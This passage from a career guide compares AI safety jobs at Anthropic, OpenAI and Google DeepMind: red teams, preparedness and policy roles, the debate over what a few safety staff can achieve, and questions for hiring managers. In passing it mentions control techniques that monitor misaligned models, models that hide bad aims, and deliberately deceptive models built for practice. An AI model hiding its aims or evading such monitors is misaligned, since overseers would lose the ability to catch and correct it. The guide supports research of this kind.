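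In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into the new Anthropic Institute, along with its groups for societal impacts and economic research. Co-founder Jack Clark leads the Institute, and Anthropic says its goal is to "tell the world what we're learning" about the challenges of powerful AI. In May, Anthropic (2026) published the Institute's research questions, many of which would drive the red team's agenda. They include whether AI favours attackers over defenders in biology and cybersecurity, and how to speed up defences that now take years to build. Governments, insurers and power grid operators need those answers at least as much as a lab deciding whether to release a model.

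The work is therefore now aimed more at people outside Anthropic, although Heaton had already described half of the team's mission as helping the world to prepare. Anthropic also expects the Institute to influence the company's own decisions, and cites the analyses of cyber threats that fed into Project Glasswing. The Institute's work should also inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose mission is to keep Anthropic working for humanity's long-term benefit.

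It is harder to tell who now runs the tests that the Responsible Scaling Policy requires. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the team's current web page, says the team will provide evidence to decision-makers in national security, policy and industry, but doesn't mention the required tests. The team still handles cybersecurity evaluations, though. Its name appears at the top of Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), and the later search for accidents covered all of its transcripts. Anthropic also has a separate risk assessment team, which it mentioned when describing how much internal access it would give outside evaluators, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Plausibly, the red team supplies evidence on some dangers and the risk assessors combine it with other evidence, but the sources don't confirm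 this.

An applicant who wants to influence release decisions should ask whether the job includes required evaluations and who receives the results. The Institute may now be a better place than the old team was for someone who would rather warn governments or help defenders.

### What happened to OpenAI's testers

OpenAI's changes began in July 2026, when its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. His work had included alignment and the preparedness evaluations. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose job now covered both research and safety. Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

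In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for biology, cybersecurity and other areas to senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and concluded that no single team now had a complete view. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

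In both accounts, different people are in charge of different dangers. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team, which matters if a danger falls between two subjects or a specialist needs colleagues' support to oppose a release. Jain might be able to keep track of all the subjects herself. The process evidently kept working, since OpenAI issued its warning about Astra about a week after the reported disbanding and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the following month.

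The merger with research could help, because a leader in charge of both can make researchers fix a problem early in training, before it leads to an argument over a launch date. But it could also hurt, because that leader has a reason to want the research to move quickly. OpenAI's framework doesn't remove this tension, since the leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendation.

Applicants should therefore ask who combines the findings on different dangers into one judgement, and whether a tester can take a disagreement to the Safety Advisory Group without a manager's approval. It would also help to hear about a recent case in which a test delayed something, and one in which testers wanted a delay and didn't get it. An interviewer who can describe only the first kind may be hiding something, or may work at a company where testers never push hard enough to be overruled.

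### Writing the lab's own rules

Some policy staff write the rules that set what a lab must do after a given test result. They decide how dangerous a model must be before extra protections apply, who reviews the evidence and what the lab will publish. The exact wording can change what the rules require. If OpenAI had defined Critical as the ability to attack *any* system without human help, Astra might not have met the definition, and OpenAI's framework would then not have required protections during development.

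Few people draft a lab's safety framework, and one lab's framework can influence another's, as Anthropic's first one seems to have done. One good drafter could therefore make a large difference. But drafters can't bind the lab's leadership, which can amend the framework when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic's did when it withdrew its commitment to pause. A rule is harder to abandon quietly if the lab has published it and an outsider checks compliance, so provisions that require publication and outside checks may be the most valuable ones to work on.

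### Dealing with governments

Other policy staff try to influence laws. At Anthropic they belong to the Public Policy team, which is separate from the Institute. The team's priorities include model safety and transparency, export controls, investment in infrastructure and protecting households from higher energy bills. Someone on the team could spend a year on electricity prices, which is worthwhile but has little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

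In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of careers, ahead of technical safety research. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* gives several reasons:

- Governments had become readier to act, and there were many more jobs.
- The field was less developed than technical research.
- Governance can reduce misuse and other dangers as well as misalignment.
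- Even a technical breakthrough may need rules to ensure that every company uses it.
- Competition was making it more likely that society would need a way to buy time.
- Industry was lobbying against laws that would reduce the risks.

A ranking from 2024 is weak evidence about the best choice at the end of 2026, but most of these reasons still make sense. But they support governance work in general, and a job at a lab is a special case. 80,000 Hours said that policy positions inside the main AI organisations can be critical. That fits people who write internal rules, since nobody outside the company can do their job. The last reason on the list counts against a lab's government team, because its staff may have to do the lobbying.

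Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI bill illustrates the difficulty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judges the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that he doesn't think it was clearly better than passing nothing. An employee who agreed with him might still have had to promote it. Someone who trusts Anthropic's judgement more will see the same job as a chance to help pass a useful law with a large company's support. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that safety depends partly on whether developers are willing or required to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and proposes principles for legislation. Legislators take a lab's support for a binding requirement seriously because the requirement would burden the lab itself.

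Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 partly because of limits like these. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he wanted to be less biased, that the constraints on what he could publish had become too much, and that some of his research would have more impact outside the industry. He still considered some constraints reasonable for a company. His reasons apply most to people whose influence depends on readers believing they are independent, and less to those who draft internal procedures that few outsiders will read.

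The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, gives both kinds of policy staff something to work on. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. All three labs already have safety teams, so the promise to form them may change little. Outside audits could have more effect, because leaders would find it harder to ignore a bad result that an outsider has also seen.

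How much outside auditors add depends on what they can see and publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to IT之家, six METR staff now have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic can't veto their reports but can ask them to remove certain kinds of information. METR takes no payment for the work. Critics still see a potential conflict of interest and want stronger government oversight. For an applicant who shares Brundage's concerns, working for an evaluator such as METR or the biosecurity group SecureBio would provide much of the access without a lab's commercial interest.

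Someone who applies to a lab's policy team in December will probably start after the January deadline. Their job would then be to get the company to follow the minimum standards and to argue for stricter ones if the first version is weak.

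## How the company and the applicant's skills change the ranking

The same job can be worth much more at one lab than at another. In January 2025 Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, described an extreme case in *Ten people on the inside*. He imagined a company in a great hurry, whose leaders talk about AI risk but don't take misalignment very seriously. Ten employees do take it seriously, but they have little political capital and can at most make themselves easier to tolerate than to fire. Shlegeris thought ten thoughtful people could still cut the company's risk substantially.

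Their safety measures would have to use little computing power, because the team would get only a small share of the company's. The measures would also have to create almost no work for other teams, or the company would drop them. They could be as complicated as the ten liked, provided nobody outside the team had to deal with the complexity. Shlegeris has an interest in this conclusion, because many of the "control" techniques that Redwood develops fit that description. These techniques monitor and restrict a misaligned model to limit the damage it could do.

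His argument favours different jobs at different companies. He thinks safety staff at a careless company with equally capable rivals should concentrate on stopping their employer from causing a catastrophe, and leave research that benefits everyone to people at other labs. He exempted Anthropic, writing in a comment that many people there would already try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more person doing that adds much less. He still saw a case for joining Anthropic to do research that other companies can use. An engineer who wants to build monitors for a lab's own AI agents should therefore look first at labs with few such engineers. A lab's existing staffing matters less for an alignment researcher whose methods will spread to other labs.

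### Could ten people do anything?

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, doubted it, replying that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody else's work harder. He thought Shlegeris was probably underestimating how complex large companies and their systems are. Even finding out what a safety measure needs to cover means pestering busy colleagues. Another commenter agreed, saying that engineers at a lab tend to move on as soon as something barely works, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

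Someone answered that Shah was generalising too much from Google, whose systems are unusually complicated. Shah said he would bet that most staff at Anthropic and OpenAI would recognise the problem of poor information flow. But he made one exception for checking records of the company's internal AI use afterwards, without delaying the work. This would probably inconvenience few people, and might also give the company information it wanted. Monitoring of this kind is central to what Redwood recommends, so the two men disagree less than the phrase "approximately zero" suggests.

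They also disagreed about computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagined the ten having 3% of the company's total. A commenter who had persuaded him to go that high reasoned that ten out of about 1,000 researchers would naively get 1%, but could get more because many of their requests would be obviously reasonable. Shah also started from 1% but guessed about 0.3%, because safety work needs less computing power than building stronger models and the company would value it less. OpenAI had promised its former Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, spread over four years. Another commenter thought 3% of the company's total was probably more than that, and said OpenAI didn't keep even that promise.

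The tenfold gap matters less than it seems, because Shah thinks a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%. The choice of people may matter more. Shah expected little from ten safety researchers picked at random, and one person who replied conceded that at least some of the ten would need hustle and political skill that are unusual in the field. So the argument is strongest for applicants who can get things done in an indifferent organisation, and weak for gifted researchers who dislike that kind of work.

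By late 2026, none of the three labs looked much like the company in Shlegeris's argument. OpenAI held back a model because of its results on alignment tests, and Google DeepMind has had an AGI safety team for many years. The argument matters most to someone comparing these labs with a company that has hardly any safety staff.

### Anthropic or Google DeepMind

In late 2024, the researcher Mark Xu suggested in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* that more safety researchers should consider working at Google DeepMind. Google has many talented people and owns its computers, so it could plausibly end up with the most capable models. Anthropic rented its computers and might lose access to them if their owner became a competitor. Xu also thought that Anthropic's stronger safety culture made it a more pleasant place to work, which would attract people even if they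 were more needed elsewhere. He had heard that many researchers joined Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind, though he had no first-hand evidence of this.

The replies raised several difficulties:

- Strong researchers may do better work when many of them are in one place, because they learn from each other and get better feedback.
- Anthropic probably gives each safety researcher more computing power, though the commenter who said so was not sure.
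- Google DeepMind is larger and more bureaucratic, so one employee has less chance of changing what it does.

Xu had anticipated the last of these. He accepted that politics and bureaucracy might make a safety researcher at Google DeepMind less productive, but he doubted that most of a researcher's impact comes from the research itself. Someone who agrees with him will care more about being present when Google makes decisions, but the slower pace is a real drawback for someone who mainly wants to publish a method that every lab can use.

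One commenter who had spent at least tens of hours on the culture of both companies thought Google DeepMind was "too intractably far gone", and that Anthropic also fell short but might become the one lab that gets safety right. Others thought people overrated the gap between the two, and pointed to Google DeepMind's work on international coordination. Two commenters who praised the Google DeepMind team also invited readers to join it.

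In another reply, someone asked whether safety at a lab is more like an O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, or like Swiss cheese. If every part of a lab's safety effort has to work, one good hire among many weak parts achieves little, and it makes sense for researchers to gather at labs where the whole effort might succeed. If safety is instead like a stack of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers most of the holes in the others, an extra layer helps even at a lab with poor defences, and researchers should spread out. Monitoring and account enforcement look more like the cheese, while training a model to have the right aims looks more like the O-ring, because a model that is good at hiding bad aims could defeat several other protections.

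Holden Karnofsky said in 80,000 Hours' October 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that he would send eight or nine of every ten talented people who care a lot about safety to the most responsible company they can think of, and the other one or two to a company that needs them more. He gave three reasons. People do better work among colleagues who share their aims. If most of the best safety people went to the worst companies, a lab would no longer gain recruits by being careful. And a company that loses its safety staff tends to move other researchers into their jobs, so a newcomer may only replace someone the company would have reassigned. His impression was also that people who had gone where they seemed most needed were more disappointed with the result.

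Karnofsky is far from neutral about which company is the most responsible. He joined Anthropic in early 2025 to advise it on the risks of advanced AI, and his wife, the company's president, has a large stake in it. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, estimated the family's stake at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern legitimate and said people shouldn't trust him. His point about incentives holds for any lab, but an applicant should decide independently whether Anthropic deserves the eight or nine.

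Hiring since then has probably not reduced the imbalance that Xu described. In December 2025 Shah told 80,000 Hours that Google DeepMind was hiring "quite a bit less" than Anthropic and OpenAI. His team was growing in the San Francisco Bay Area, which removes one old reason for American researchers to choose Anthropic. In July 2026 his team was recruiting again, while Anthropic was advertising dozens of safeguards jobs. But hiring rates don't show how many researchers each lab already has. A shortage of vacancies also weakens Xu's argument, because if hundreds of people compete for a few places at Google DeepMind, the lab could hire a strong runner-up instead, which lowers M.

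### Which skills are scarce

Shah's team has plenty of ideas about what to do, but he said in the December 2025 interview that it lacked people who want to "do the obvious thing and land it" rather than find the ideal solution and write a paper about it.

This is because Google builds Gemini as a single set of model weights that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, answering quickly, working in many languages and behaving safely. A change that improves one of these often damages another that seems unrelated. If training examples that make the model more honest also make it worse at something else, Google may not be able to use them. Someone has to find the problem, fix it, and convince the people responsible for the other requirements to accept the change. Filters that run outside the model are easier to change, but they can't solve every problem.

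According to Shah, this has shifted the team's needs from machine-learning research towards software engineering. Wiblin summarises the challenge as landing "the obvious useful thing inside a complicated organisation". An experienced engineer without a publication record may therefore have a higher M on an alignment team than the job title suggests. A researcher who wants to invent methods may have a lower M there than at a lab or nonprofit with fewer ideas to implement. Research judgement still matters, because a safety measure needs a good test, and it is easy to build a test that makes the measure look better than it is.

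Shah was describing one team a year ago. AI agents can now do more of the coding, but they are less likely to have taken over persuading another team to accept a change. He also recommended a job outside his team, in which security engineers would apply control techniques to Google's own AI agents. He expects the company to rely mainly on those techniques, in the medium term, to argue that Gemini won't cause harm through loss of control. Someone with a security background can therefore work on misalignment without becoming an alignment researcher.

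Karnofsky argued more broadly that the field can use many kinds of people. Around 2016, he said, someone worried about AI could theorise about alignment or try to persuade others to worry, and could rarely tell whether either was working. Now there are many jobs with a manager, a defined task and a visible result. 80,000 Hours counted 39 projects that he was excited about. They include training deliberately deceptive models so that researchers can practise catching them, writing the document that sets out how a model should behave, and working out how long companies should keep records of AI use so that investigators can trace an accident. That last project suits a privacy lawyer better than a programmer. He thought slightly too many people were working on federal policy in the United States, given how little appetite for regulation he saw in mid-2025.

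His view of security shows how other companies can change the value of a job. If ten labs have similar models and one lab's models become impossible to steal, a thief can steal from another lab, so the world gains little until nearly all ten are secure. But each lab that protects its models against tampering helps, whatever the other labs do. If an attacker has secretly tampered with the models of seven labs, people can still rely on those of the other three. On this reasoning, a security specialist who joins the only careful lab should prefer protecting its models from tampering to protecting them from theft.

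When it isn't obvious which of several strong options would do the most good, Karnofsky tells people to choose the job where they would thrive. He thinks estimates of impact become so noisy at that point that personal fit is the better guide. He also dislikes the idea of people forcing themselves into jobs they hate because the jobs are important in theory.

### An example with invented numbers

Noise soon dominates the product S × F × M from the start of this guide, as this table of invented numbers illustrates. The applicant is a machine-learning engineer who has offers from a safeguards team and an alignment team and is better at safeguards work.

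| Job | S: share of all risk | F: part the team can reach | M: reduction from one more person | Benefit: share of all risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 20% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| Alignment research | 60% | 20% | 0.02% | 0.0024% |
| Safeguards, if other labs copy the work | 20% | 15% | 0.1% | 0.003% |

Alignment research starts slightly ahead, because the engineer's M is five times as high in safeguards as in alignment research and would have to be six times as high for the two teams to tie.

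If other labs adopted some of the safeguards team's methods, raising F from 10% to 15%, that alone would put safeguards ahead, at 0.003%. Orr and his critic disagreed on this point. A modest difference in skill would also reverse the order. If the engineer's M in safeguards were 0.13% instead of 0.1%, the benefit would be 0.0026% without any copying. Shah takes catastrophic misalignment seriously enough to work on it, but he doesn't expect it by default. An applicant who agrees with him might put its share of the risk at 40%, which would cut the benefit of alignment research to 0.0016% and again put safeguards ahead.

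Nobody knows any of these inputs to within 20%, the size of the original gap. If each of the three could be twice or half its stated value, the benefit of the safeguards job could be anywhere from 0.00025% to 0.016%, and that of the alignment job from 0.0003% to 0.0192%. These ranges overlap almost completely, so an applicant who picks alignment research because 0.0024% is larger than 0.002% is picking at random.

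The exercise still helps find the assumption that decides the ranking. The applicant can change one number at a time, within a believable range, and see whether the order changes. Here a fairly small change in F is enough to change it, so it is worth spending an afternoon finding out whether other labs have used anything the safeguards team published. If the engineer were equally good at both jobs, alignment research would score six times as high, and only a much larger error could reverse the order. The table also leaves out any harm from speeding up AI, and a small difference in that harm between the teams could outweigh everything else.

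### Questions for the hiring manager

**Who acts on the team's output?** A useful answer names a person and explains what happens when that person disagrees with the team. Shah gives a good example in describing his own team, which has an advisory role. If he thinks a launch is unsafe, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who used to run safety and now helps lead the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agrees, she recommends against the launch, but Google's chief executive can overrule them both. OpenAI put its safety teams under a new leader in July 2026, so applicants there may want to ask whether the way safety concerns are escalated has changed since.

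**What did the team change in the past year?** The applicant is looking for something the company would otherwise have done differently. Karnofsky gave an example from Anthropic. When the company adopted its safety framework, the security team said it couldn't meet the requirements without more staff, and it got the staff. Describing the team's effort is a poor substitute because, as Shah pointed out, a company could boast of spending 1,000 hours testing a model even if it ignored everything the testers found.

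**What gets published?** A team's publications largely determine whether other labs can benefit from its work, and so how high F can go. Some secrecy is sensible, because details of a test for biological weapons could help someone build a weapon. Some delay is also normal. Shah said his team often relies on a test for its own decisions well before the test is robust enough for a paper. An applicant can ask what the team last published, how long approval took, and whether another company has used the result. The applicant can also check whether the publication describes a method that other labs are likely to adopt. Shah's advice to outside researchers suggests that the most likely candidate is a simple method that uses little computing power, doesn't slow the model's answers and doesn't need several teams to cooperate.

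**What would make the applicant leave?** Only the applicant can answer this, preferably before signing, because owning a lot of company shares can change anyone's judgement. Karnofsky said he would want no further part in a project if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. He advised against basing the whole decision on one company pledge, because labs revise their pledges, and preferred to judge a long record of decisions. A former OpenAI employee, replying to Shlegeris, said they had left partly because the leadership seemed untrustworthy, and that bad safety policies had not been a significant factor. Shlegeris usually advises people, depending on their skills, against leaving a company that has very few safety staff.

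The applicant can still learn some of the facts by asking the manager why the last few people left the team, and whether departing employees have to sign anything that would stop them from criticising the company.
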